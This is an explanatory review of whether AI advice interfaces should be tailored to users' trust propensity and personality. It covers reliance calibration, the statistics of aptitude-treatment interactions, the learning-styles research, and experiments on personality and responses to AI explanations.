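# Tailoring AI Interfaces to Users' Personality and Disposition to Trust

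## What does it mean to fit an AI interface to a person's disposition to trust?

Many AI systems work as advisers. A program marks a mole as probably malignant or a hotel review as probably fake, and a person decides whether to accept that judgment. Some people follow nearly all such advice and others often override it. This seems to depend partly on how readily they trust machines in general and how much they like to think problems through for themselves. Both habits can lead to mistakes, because the advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Tailoring by trait is the proposal to measure or infer these stable characteristics and choose the interface accordingly, so that a trusting user and a wary one see the same AI's advice presented in different ways. The aim is for both users to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

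*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) traces the problem of misplaced trust in computers to the 1980s, when researchers noticed that people followed computer-based decision aids even when the advice was clearly wrong. In 1987, Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how users could match their trust in such aids to how trustworthy the aids were.

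### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it, mostly using the definitions in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals under "uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or accepting a recommendation. Trust usually leads to reliance, but an operator may trust a system fully and have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

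Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing choices, for instance by counting how often a person switches to the AI's answer. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study that records only the switching has not measured trust.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. With AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance means doing neither. Raees and Papangelis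 (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate AI will perform well without having shown any ability to notice its mistakes.

### Where a person's trust comes from

A review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also called *Trust in automation*, covers 127 studies and sorts the sources of a person's trust in a system into three layers. Dispositional trust, or trust propensity, is a person's general readiness to trust automation before any contact with a particular system. Age, gender, culture and personality influence it, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. For example, a driver may trust the car's automation on an empty motorway but take the wheel to overtake in the rain. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration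 for human-AI collaboration* divides it further into what a person believes before first use and what they come to believe during use.

Trust propensity is the only one of these layers that a designer could know in advance and expect to remain stable, though perhaps not completely. Lee and See cite Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a well-known questionnaire on trust in other people. Scores taken seven months apart correlated at 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so either the trait is real but changes over time, or the questionnaire measures it imperfectly.

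Proposals for tailoring also draw on broader traits. Psychologists usually describe personality on five scales, called the Big Five: openness (curiosity and interest in new things), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry). Some of these traits are plausibly related to trust in machines. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, agreeable and conscientious participants reported more trust, although earlier studies had found mixed results for conscientiousness.

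Need for cognition is a narrower trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It concerns preference more than ability. People high in it take on hard problems for their own sake, while people low in it prefer shortcuts, which makes an AI's answer appealing to them.

### The argument for tailoring

Differences in users' disposition to trust might fade with experience. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes how users combine their prior leanings with what they see a system do. They revise their view after conspicuous successes and failures. After enough of these, trusting and distrustful users might come to hold much the same opinion of a system.

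Lee and See described how a small difference in initial trust can grow into a large one. Suppose two operators receive the same new controller, and one is slightly more trusting than the other. That difference can be enough for her to switch the controller on while he stays with manual control. As she watches it work, her trust grows. She then checks it less, so her trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. He never sees it perform, so he has no reason to trust it more, and his trust may even decline. They end up with very different levels of trust, which the controller's quality doesn't explain because both received the same one. Lee and See offered this feedback loop as a possible reason why experimenters kept finding large individual differences, with some people settling into fully automatic control and others into fully manual control.

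If the loop works like this, a single design leaves both operators miscalibrated. An interface could instead show each the evidence they need, the faults for her and the successes for him. Lee and See told designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, and to consider individual differences when evaluating a system, but they did not propose tailoring the interface to each person. The abstract of *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, an experiment with 250 participants, comes closer to that proposal: developers must understand how traits influence reliance if AI support is to serve diverse users.

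Lee and See describe an older kind of matching, which had a different purpose. In work by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while softer phrasing appealed to submissive ones. Such matching makes software more welcome whether or not its advice is good, so the same knowledge of a person's traits can also be used to manipulate them.

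Two of the loop argument's weak points come from Lee and See. First, disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship goes on. Second, people can observe some automation without relying on it. An operator can observe a pump controller only while it runs the pump, but a system that highlights possible targets on a screen is visible even to someone who ignores it.

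AI advice often resembles the highlighted targets, in that people can check it without following it. A shop manager who overrides a forecast of next week's sales can still compare it with the actual sales, so a distrustful manager can learn as much about the forecasts as a trusting one. But a doctor who dismisses a warning about a mole and sends the patient home may never hear how the case turned out. The loop should therefore be strongest where the AI acts on the user's behalf, or where a person can find out whether the advice was right only by following it.

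### What a designer can change

The main things designers can adapt are explanations, uncertainty displays and friction. A program that advises doctors on moles can illustrate all three.

For a trusting doctor, the explanation (the reasons given with a recommendation) could focus on the program's limits, noting for example that the training data held few photographs of skin like this patient's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), summing up earlier work, reports that explanations of where and why an AI might fail improve decisions about reliance more than generic accounts of its reasoning do. For a distrustful doctor, the explanation could focus on the evidence for the recommendation, with the irregular border outlined on the photograph.

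*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested something close to this second design. Showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent. In one task, showing explanations on every case increased under-reliance among users whose trust was low, possibly because they saw many misleading ones. The experiment adapted to the user's trust at the moment, which may not reflect a lasting trait.

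An uncertainty display shows how likely the AI is to be wrong, in numbers, words or pictures. The trusting doctor might get a conspicuous warning on every doubtful case, saying that the program is wrong about three in ten moles of this kind. For the distrustful doctor, the display could highlight the cases where the program is likely to be right, and add that it was right on 19 of the last 20 of them. The two statements draw attention to different cases, but both must be true, and both are worthless if the program's estimates of its own accuracy are poor.

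Friction is any design feature that slows a user's acceptance of a recommendation or sets a condition on it. The trusting doctor would have to enter a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The distrustful doctor would see the recommendation beside the photograph from the start and could accept it with one click.

### Level of acceptance and discrimination

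Whether such designs help depends on what they change in the user's behaviour, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user who rejects its answer gives the opposite one, so the final answer is wrong whenever the user accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

Ada accepts every answer, so she makes 30 errors, all of them over-reliance. Ben is suspicious and rejects half of the answers at random. He rejects 35 of the 70 right answers and accepts 15 of the 30 wrong ones, making 50 errors.

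| How the user decides | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything (Ada) | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Accepts half at random (Ben) | 50 | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Accepts 70 at random | 70 | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones | 68 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Accepts 50, all of them right | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

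Suppose that a tailored interface persuades Ben to accept more answers. As long as he still chooses at random, every ten extra acceptances add seven right answers and three wrong ones, so he makes four fewer errors. At 70 acceptances, his acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy, but he still makes 42 errors. He can only get down to Ada's 30 by accepting everything. General warnings would harm Ada. If they lead her to reject 20 answers at random, her errors rise from 30 to 38.

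The user in the bottom row accepts as many answers as Ben but makes 30 fewer errors, because that user has better discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. An interface can greatly change how many answers a user accepts without improving discrimination at all.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) quantify this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare three scores. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of all the information in each case. R<sub>m</sub> is the score of the same decision-maker if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. B is the participants' actual score. R − R<sub>m</sub> is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and R<sub>m</sub>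 − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

If the ideal decision-maker could spot every mistake, R in the example would be 100. Someone who accepts only 50 answers can score at most 80, so 20 of Ben's 50 errors come from his level and 30 from poor discrimination. All 30 of Ada's errors count as errors of level, but telling her to accept fewer answers would help only if she knew which ones to reject.

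Both problems appeared when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggested explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail, rather than attempts to adjust their overall trust.

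*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement in the overall level of acceptance. The study pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, in which the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its advice in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. They were weak at telling good advice from bad and usually kept their first answer. These averages imply that in 1,000 cases the AI would rightly contradict people about 210 times and wrongly about 130 times, and that people would make roughly 165 errors in these disagreements. If they had always accepted the AI's advice, they would have made 130. A general push towards acceptance would therefore have helped a little, but people could have avoided the remaining errors only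 by better distinguishing good advice from bad.

Trust propensity is relevant to how much a person trusts an AI overall. It is a general expectation that the person brings to every case, so it holds no information about which of the AI's answers are wrong. Knowing that Ben is distrustful gives a designer a reason to encourage more trust, but doesn't show how to help him pick out the right answers. A display that flags the doubtful cases could help him do that, but it could help Ada too, whatever her disposition. Need for cognition is somewhat more relevant to picking out the right answers, since people who enjoy thinking may check more, though they won't necessarily check well. Even the link between propensity and overall trust is weaker than it sounds. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), propensity correlated at only 0.22 with stated trust in the AI, and not significantly with reliance.

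One older result suggests that people who tend to trust automation may be better at noticing when it fails. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See thought that trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, and called for more research. If they were right, putting extra obstacles in front of high scorers would slow down the people who need them least.

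## What kind of experiment would show that tailoring by trait works?

The complacency experiment linked a trait to how well people supervise a machine, but a designer needs to know whether people with different scores on that trait should get different interfaces.

Tailoring is justified only if assigning interfaces by trait leads to better decisions than giving everyone the same interface. Two other claims are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that a trait predicts trust, so that people high in trust propensity trust an AI more whichever interface they use. The second is that a trait changes the effect of an interface, for example that a warning improves trusting users' decisions more than wary users'. Both can be true even when tailoring leads to no better decisions than a single interface would.

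Cronbach made the same point about aptitude tests in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957). Suppose pupils with high scores learn more under every teaching method, and one method is best for all pupils. The test predicts results correctly, but Cronbach called such a predictor "useless" because every pupil should get the same method.

### Calculating the gain

The gain from tailoring is the average over users of the best result for each trait group, minus the result of the best single interface. In symbols:

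G = Σ<sub>g</sub> p<sub>g</sub> max<sub>i</sub> S(i, g) − max<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> p<sub>g</sub> S(i, g)

Here p<sub>g</sub> is the share of users in trait group g, and S(i, g) is that group's average score with interface i. The first term is the average score across all users when each group gets its own best interface. The second is the average score when everyone gets the single interface that is best overall.

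Suppose the score is the share of decisions that users get right, and that half of the users have low trust propensity (wary) and half have high trust propensity (trusting).

| | Wary users | Trusting users | Average if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, interface A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Case 1, interface B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Case 2, interface A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.675 |
| Case 2, interface B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

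In case 1, trusting users score higher than wary users with either interface, and switching from A to B adds 0.15 to their score but only 0.05 to that of wary users. But B is better for both groups, so tailoring the interface to the trait produces no gain over giving everyone B.

In case 2, wary users do best with A and trusting users with B. This is a crossover interaction, meaning that the lines for the two interfaces cross on a graph with the trait on the horizontal axis. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008), a review of research on matching teaching to pupils, shows that if the method is on the horizontal axis instead, the lines can cross even when one method is best for everyone.

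In case 2, tailoring raises the average from 0.70, when everyone gets B, to 0.75, a gain of five right decisions per hundred. All of the gain comes from the wary users, since the trusting users would get B anyway. With two groups of equal size, the gain is therefore half of the smaller of the two opposite effects, here half of 0.10, or 0.05.

This assumes that the designer knows which group each user belongs to. A wary user mislabelled as trusting loses 0.10, and a trusting user mislabelled as wary loses 0.15. If the questionnaire mislabels the same share of both groups, the gain is 0.05 minus 0.125 times that share. At 30 per cent the gain falls to 0.0125. At 40 per cent it is zero, and above that the designer should give everyone B.

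Error rates like these are plausible. If scores on Rotter's trust questionnaire follow a bell curve, their seven-month correlation of 0.56 means that about 31 per cent of people would move from one half of the sample to the other between the two tests. Some of that movement is error in the second test, so the first test would mislabel fewer people than that. If the trait hadn't changed, the label would be wrong for about 23 per cent of people, and the gain in case 2 would be 0.021.

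Tailoring can also be worthwhile without a crossover in accuracy if one of the interfaces has a drawback, such as delay. Pashler and colleagues accept that sorting people might be worthwhile when a method helps one group and does nothing for the other, and Snow (1976), in *Research on Aptitudes*, likewise mentions costs. Suppose friction adds 0.06 to trusting users' accuracy and nothing to wary users'. If the delay is as bad as losing 0.02 of accuracy, the net effect of friction is 0.04 for trusting users and −0.02 for wary ones. The best interface then differs between the groups, and tailoring gains 0.01. The scores in the formula should therefore account for users' time, and the gain has to be large enough to justify measuring the trait.

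### Matched, mismatched and best-single conditions

To measure the gain from tailoring directly, researchers first need a rule, from theory or earlier data, for assigning interfaces by trait. They then measure the trait in new participants and randomly assign people within each trait group to one of three conditions. Participants get the interface the rule prescribes for them in the matched condition, the opposite one in the mismatched condition, and the one that did best overall in the earlier data in the best-single condition.

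Without the best-single condition, a harmful tailoring rule can look successful. In case 1, giving everyone B would score 0.75. A researcher might instead expect A to suit wary users and B to suit trusting ones. The matched condition would then score 0.725 and the mismatched condition 0.675, which the researcher could take as support for tailoring if the experiment had only those two conditions. A driving study of tailored explanations included a best-single condition.

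The mismatched condition helps show whether the trait is responsible for a benefit. People may simply try harder when they believe software suits them. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students false results from a learning-styles test. The students scored higher with material that matched the style they were told they had, but matching their measured style brought no benefit. Researchers running a tailoring experiment should therefore tell participants in every condition the same thing about how the system chose their interface.

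Researchers should fix the rule before they collect the final data. The formula can never give a negative gain, because picking the best interface for each group always does at least as well as picking one for everybody. In a small sample, chance alone can make A look better in one group and B in the other, so a researcher who uses the same data to choose the rule and estimate the gain can find a benefit from a useless trait.

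The main outcome should be the decisions people make on the same set of cases, rather than their ratings of trust or satisfaction. Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people have stable preferences about how they receive information, but they argue that this doesn't show which method works. In experiments by Massa and Mayer, students' stated preference for words or pictures predicted the kind of help they chose in an electronics lesson, but students who received the kind they preferred did no better. Users could likewise prefer an AI interface without making better decisions with it, so researchers should count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance.

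### Why these experiments need many participants

An experiment large enough to show that B beats A may be far too small to show that a trait changes B's advantage. Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. To estimate B's average advantage (the main effect), a researcher compares two halves of the sample. To estimate the interaction, the researcher calculates B's advantage in each of two trait groups and subtracts one from the other. This uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, so the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is twice as large.

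Interactions also tend to be smaller than main effects. If B adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. Because the interaction is half as large as the main effect and its estimate is twice as noisy, the researcher needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect it.

If 200 participants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the main effect, they give only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take 3,200 participants. A significant result from the smaller experiment would also overstate the interaction more than threefold on average, because only large overestimates reach significance.

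The factor of 16 depends on the shape of the interaction. If B adds 40 points in one group and nothing in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction for this reason. A strong crossover is even easier to detect. In case 2, B's average advantage is only 0.025, but the interaction is 0.25. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, about 45 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

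However, the gain in case 2 is much smaller than the interaction. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the matched and best-single conditions would take about 280 people, or about 4,500 if the questionnaire mislabels 30 per cent of users. Researchers could cut both numbers to about a quarter by testing only people labelled as wary, since those labelled as trusting get B in either condition. Even then, with 30 per cent mislabelled, they would need more than 1,100 participants to detect a gain of about one decision in a hundred.

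Many researchers make the problem worse by splitting their sample at the median of the trait. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) criticises this practice. Researchers who study friction, for example, have divided people into a high and a low half on need for cognition. This puts someone just above the median in the same group as the highest scorer, and in the opposite group from someone just below the median. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the split reduces precision about as much as discarding a third of the participants.

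A median split also hides the score at which the designer should switch interfaces. Cronbach plotted each treatment's results as a line against the aptitude score. The better treatment changes where the lines cross, and that point may be far from the median. If one interface is better only for the wariest tenth of users, a median split could easily miss it.

Some researchers compare only people with very high and very low scores. This often makes an effect easier to detect, but Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) warn that it also affects the standardised effect size and how readers can interpret the results. Designers of a working product also have to choose an interface for people with middling scores, who probably have the least to gain from tailoring.

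Median splits also give researchers more chances to find an effect by luck. The statistics blog Data Colada suggests that many published interactions arose this way, when researchers didn't get the result they wanted and then split their sample by some characteristic. Another common error, according to the blog, is to conclude that an interaction exists because an effect is significant in one group and not in the other.

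To show that B works better for trusting users than for wary ones, a researcher has to test the difference between its effects on the two groups. Suppose B improves decisions among trusting users with p = 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, and among wary users with p = 0.2, which they would usually dismiss. These results don't show that B works only for trusting users. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows how little separates such results. The two effects are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If both estimates are equally precise, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

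### The same question in education

Educational psychologists have spent decades looking for interactions of this kind. Cronbach started the search in his 1957 presidential address to American psychologists. He argued that experimental psychologists looked for "the one best way" of treating everybody, while those who studied individual differences measured people but seldom compared treatments. He wanted the two groups to look together for aptitude-treatment interactions, in which the best teaching method depends on a characteristic of the pupil.

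One of his examples came from Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna, who showed some children a film about a boy at the zoo and had others read the text of its soundtrack. Average comprehension was nearly the same in both groups, but scores on a general mental test correlated at 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. If scores were equally spread in the two groups, showing the film to children with above-average test scores and giving the text to the rest would have raised average comprehension by about 0.19 standard deviations.

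Nearly two decades later, Snow reported that he and Cronbach had concluded from the studies since then that such interactions existed, but few were well understood and none were ready for use in teaching. Some of the stronger findings involved personality. In an experiment by Domino, students who liked to achieve independently did best when the instructor encouraged independence, and students who preferred to conform did best in a structured course. Dowaliby and Schumer found that anxious students learned more when the teacher dominated the class, and less anxious students learned more when they could participate. Domino replicated this result, but a later experiment by Peterson, which varied structure and participation separately, produced much more complicated results.

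Psychotherapists also hoped to match treatments to patients. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, found very few replicable interactions, which they attributed partly to small samples. Cronbach and Snow had recommended about 100 people per treatment, but a fairly typical therapy study had 116 patients across four treatment conditions. Smith and Sechrest expected better research to reveal treatments that work for people in general more often than treatments that suit only some.

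Meanwhile, schools had adopted a simpler form of the idea, the theory of learning styles, which holds that pupils learn best when teaching matches their style. "Visual learners" should get pictures, for example, and "auditory learners" should listen. By 2004 reviewers had counted 71 different schemes, and companies were selling tests and training courses. Pashler and colleagues said that to justify matching teaching to style, researchers must sort learners by style, randomly assign the learners in each group to different teaching methods, give everyone the same test, and find that different methods work best for different groups.

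Pashler and colleagues found only one study that arguably met these conditions, and they thought it weak. Sternberg and colleagues tested 324 gifted students but based the key result on the 112 with one outstanding strength, after removing outliers without explaining why. Several sound experiments contradicted the theory. Massa and Mayer, for instance, tried nearly 20 measures of whether students were verbal or visual learners and found no support for teaching the two groups differently. Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no good reason to use the tests, though many versions of the theory remained untested.

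Later reviews disagree about the average effect of matching. Aslaksen and Lorås (2018), in *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, found no overall improvement. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched teaching beat unmatched teaching by about 0.3 standard deviations. This result doesn't by itself show that tailoring works because, as in case 1, matched teaching can beat unmatched teaching even when one method is best for everybody.

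Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger therefore also counted how often matching helped at least two of the style groups in a study. Counting any positive difference, however small, they found that it did so on 11 of 42 outcome measures, or 26 per cent. If each group's result had been a coin toss, about a quarter of the measures would have qualified, so the count is hardly evidence of real crossovers. Most of the studies with a crossover also failed to meet the review's quality standards. And although teachers have to teach pupils who don't clearly fit a style, 85 per cent of the studies left out some participants like that.

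The search also drew attention away from improvements that help everyone. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger cite a benefit of about 0.7 standard deviations when learners look at pictures while hearing an explanation instead of reading it. That is about twice the average benefit they found for matching, and it doesn't require teachers to test anyone's style or prepare several versions of a lesson.

Pashler and colleagues were more hopeful about narrow measures of how a person handles a particular task. Callender and McDaniel gave students a textbook chapter with or without embedded questions. With the questions, students who had trouble forming a coherent picture of what they read learned more about the topics the questions covered. Students who were good at this gained nothing from the questions and did worse on the rest of the chapter. The study used only one chapter and needs replication, but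 its measure relates directly to the problem the questions were meant to fix. For AI advice, a comparable measure would probably be how well a person spots the AI's mistakes in a given task, which is much more specific than trust propensity.

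## Do personality traits predict how people respond to AI explanations?

Tailoring explanations by trait makes sense only if people with different personalities respond to explanations differently, and researchers disagree about whether they do. The dispute centres on two studies, each with 149 participants. Their main results were similar, but the researchers interpreted them differently. One group concluded that lay users may be more alike than different and that personalising explanations could be a "rabbit hole", while the other concluded that the field had measured people too crudely.

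### Two studies of 149 people

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked participants to imagine working for a social media company whose new AI system flagged comments as toxic or non-toxic. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could. For each comment, the interface highlighted the ten words that most influenced the AI's judgment and showed their weights in a bar chart. The weights came from LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input and records how the AI's output shifts. In one comment complaining that people can no longer use the word "bastard", that word had a weight of 0.83 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants could correct the label, add words or change the weights.

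Before the task, participants filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and rated their experience with AI. The researchers then measured how much participants engaged with the system, how much they trusted it and how well they thought they understood it. A 15-point test measured how well they actually understood it. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each outcome changed with each characteristic when the other characteristics stayed the same.

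| Outcome | Share of variation explained | p-value of the model | Significant predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.015 | 0.73 | none |
| Perceived understanding | 0.015 | 0.21 | none |
| Actual understanding (age included) | 0.111 | below 0.001 | openness, age |
| Trust | 0.037 | 0.063 | openness |

The share of variation explained is adjusted R², which includes a penalty for the number of predictors. A value near or below zero means the traits predict no better than guessing the average for everybody. Only the model for actual understanding was significant. In that model, participants scored about 1.7 points lower on average for every 30 years of age, and about half a point lower for each extra point of openness on the seven-point scale. More conscientious participants also scored lower, but they tended to be older, and the link was no longer significant after controlling for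 age and the other traits. Gender and experience with AI did not predict any of the outcomes.

The openness result is odd, since curious people would presumably find a new system easier to understand and trust, not harder. Nimmo and colleagues suspected the questionnaire, because its ten items measure openness less reliably than the other traits. The result could also be due to chance. Five traits and four outcomes make 20 tests, so on average one would reach significance at the 5 per cent level even if personality made no difference. Openness had two significant results, one of them in a model that wasn't significant as a whole.

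In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) set out to check these findings with better measurements. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a ten-question test on machine learning, and invited only people who got at least half of the test right. Participants read short descriptions of eight people from the 1994 American census and judged whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged the same eight people again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation came from SHAP, a method borrowed from game theory that calculates how much each fact contributed to a prediction. A chart showed, for example, how much a person's education or working hours had raised or lowered the estimate.

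Asking twice let the researchers measure how often participants changed their answers and how their confidence and trust changed. They also measured inappropriate reliance, the share of the eight cases in which a participant either switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one or kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

Khadar and colleagues first used linear models, as Nimmo and colleagues had done, and again found almost nothing. With demographics, experience and personality in the model, no personality trait significantly predicted any of the five outcomes. Only the knowledge test score was a significant predictor. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 0.1 points more confidence in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 6.

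They then tried generalized additive models. A linear model assumes that each extra point of conscientiousness has the same effect, which gives a straight line on a graph. A generalized additive model lets the line bend by an amount estimated from the data. If people with middling scores were the most confident, for example, a curve could show that pattern but a straight line could miss it. The researchers also let the effects of openness and neuroticism vary with hours of experience in machine learning.

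| Outcome | Share of variation explained by the curved model | Significant terms involving personality |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust | 0.26 | neuroticism combined with experience |
| Change in confidence | 0.23 | conscientiousness; openness combined with experience |
| Confidence in the AI | 0.22 | openness combined with experience |
| Answers changed | 0.002 | none |
| Inappropriate reliance | −0.007 | agreeableness, conscientiousness |

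The linear models had explained between 1 and 7 per cent of the variation in the first three outcomes. Khadar and colleagues took the improvement as a first sign that personality does matter, but that the relationship is nonlinear.

### What these studies could and could not detect

The model for change in trust used flexible curves, which can fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones. It was about as flexible as a model with 28 separate parameters, or one for every five participants. Fitting the same curves to new participants would show how much of the pattern was real.

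The curved models tested 14 terms on each of five outcomes, and 12 of the 70 tests were significant, where chance alone would produce three or four. The p-values of such models are only approximate, but the excess is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of them. Six of the 12 involved personality, and the others involved gender, education and experience.

It is harder to say which of the personality results would hold up. The best candidate is conscientiousness, which predicted changes in confidence both alone and alongside the other predictors. Khadar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with data visualisations in which people of average conscientiousness were the most confident. In their own data, however, confidence rose sharply with conscientiousness, dipped and then rose a little again, so the two patterns don't quite match. Their account of neuroticism would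 fit almost any result, because they suggest it could improve or worsen trust depending on whether people doubt the AI or their own knowledge. People who did well on the knowledge test showed less inappropriate reliance when the researchers analysed the test alone (p < 0.05), but not in the combined model (p = 0.90).

For tailoring, the last two rows of the table matter most, because they describe what participants did and not how they felt. Even the flexible models explained none of the variation in those rows. This isn't good evidence for the "more alike than different" view, because the measure of inappropriate reliance was too weak to test it. The average participant relied inappropriately in 22 per cent of cases, or nearly two of the eight. If every participant had had the same 22 per cent chance of doing so each time, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of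 about 0.15. The actual figure was 0.14. The scores therefore give no sign that some participants relied on the AI more wisely than others, and personality can't predict differences that the measure didn't detect.

The choice of cases made this worse. Khadar and colleagues deliberately picked eight people whose income was hard for the AI to predict, and it was right about four of them. When an AI is right half of the time, someone who accepts more of its advice over-relies more often and under-relies less often, so the total number of errors stays roughly the same. A trait that made people far more willing to follow the AI could therefore have left inappropriate reliance unchanged. Such a trait should still have affected the number of answers people changed, where participants differed somewhat more than chance would explain. No trait predicted that number, although by the same calculation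 chance accounted for about two thirds of its variation too.

Both studies were also small for this purpose. A study of 149 people has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23, close to the 0.22 that an earlier experiment found between trust propensity and stated trust. For a correlation of 0.1, the chance is only about 23 per cent. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledged that they could have missed very small effects, but their results make it unlikely that any of the Big Five strongly shapes trust in a system like theirs.

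The most serious limitation is that neither study varied the type of explanation. Everyone in the first study saw word weights, and everyone in the second saw SHAP charts. If anxious people understood an AI better from a sentence and calm people understood it better from a chart, neither study could have detected it. Khadar and colleagues also never showed the AI's prediction without an explanation, so a link between a trait and trust in their data might reflect a response to the AI rather than to the explanation. Nimmo and colleagues list the single type of explanation among their limitations. Their evidence that users are alike comes from responses to one display, so it provides little evidence about whether different people need different displays.

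### Experiments that varied the explanation

In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed 224 people 60 blurred photographs of everyday objects, each with a label from a simulated AI. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy". A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as that the object looked like a trophy. A third group saw the label with a meaningful explanation, such as that the object had a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Participants rated how much they agreed with each label on a seven-point scale.

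More neurotic participants agreed more with labels that had no explanation than with explained ones, while the type of explanation made no difference to less neurotic participants. For each extra point of neuroticism, a meaningful explanation lowered agreement by a further 0.13 points compared with no explanation, and an empty one by 0.15. People who were less comfortable with technology showed a similar pattern. Because the empty explanation had about the same effect as the meaningful one, these participants were probably reacting to the extra text rather than its content.

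Pias and colleagues recommended that designers give no explanations to users who are high in neuroticism and uncomfortable with technology. Their experiment doesn't support this, because one label in five was wrong and their analysis counted agreement with right and wrong labels together. Leaving out explanations would make these users agree with the labels more often, but it might do so by making them accept more mistakes.

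The statistical evidence is also weak. Both neuroticism results only just reached significance. Pias and colleagues reported no effect for conscientiousness, but its estimated interaction with meaningful explanations was −0.15, slightly larger than the one for neuroticism, though less precise. The experiment therefore can't show that neuroticism matters here and conscientiousness doesn't.

Trust propensity is another candidate predictor, and it concerns trust more directly than the Big Five do. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) describes a virtual reality experiment in which 40 people used a public transport assistant, half of them with explanations. People with a higher propensity to trust technology said they trusted the assistant more, and so did people who received explanations. Neither result appeared in the behavioural measure of trust. However, with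 20 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of explanations on behaviour only if that effect was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

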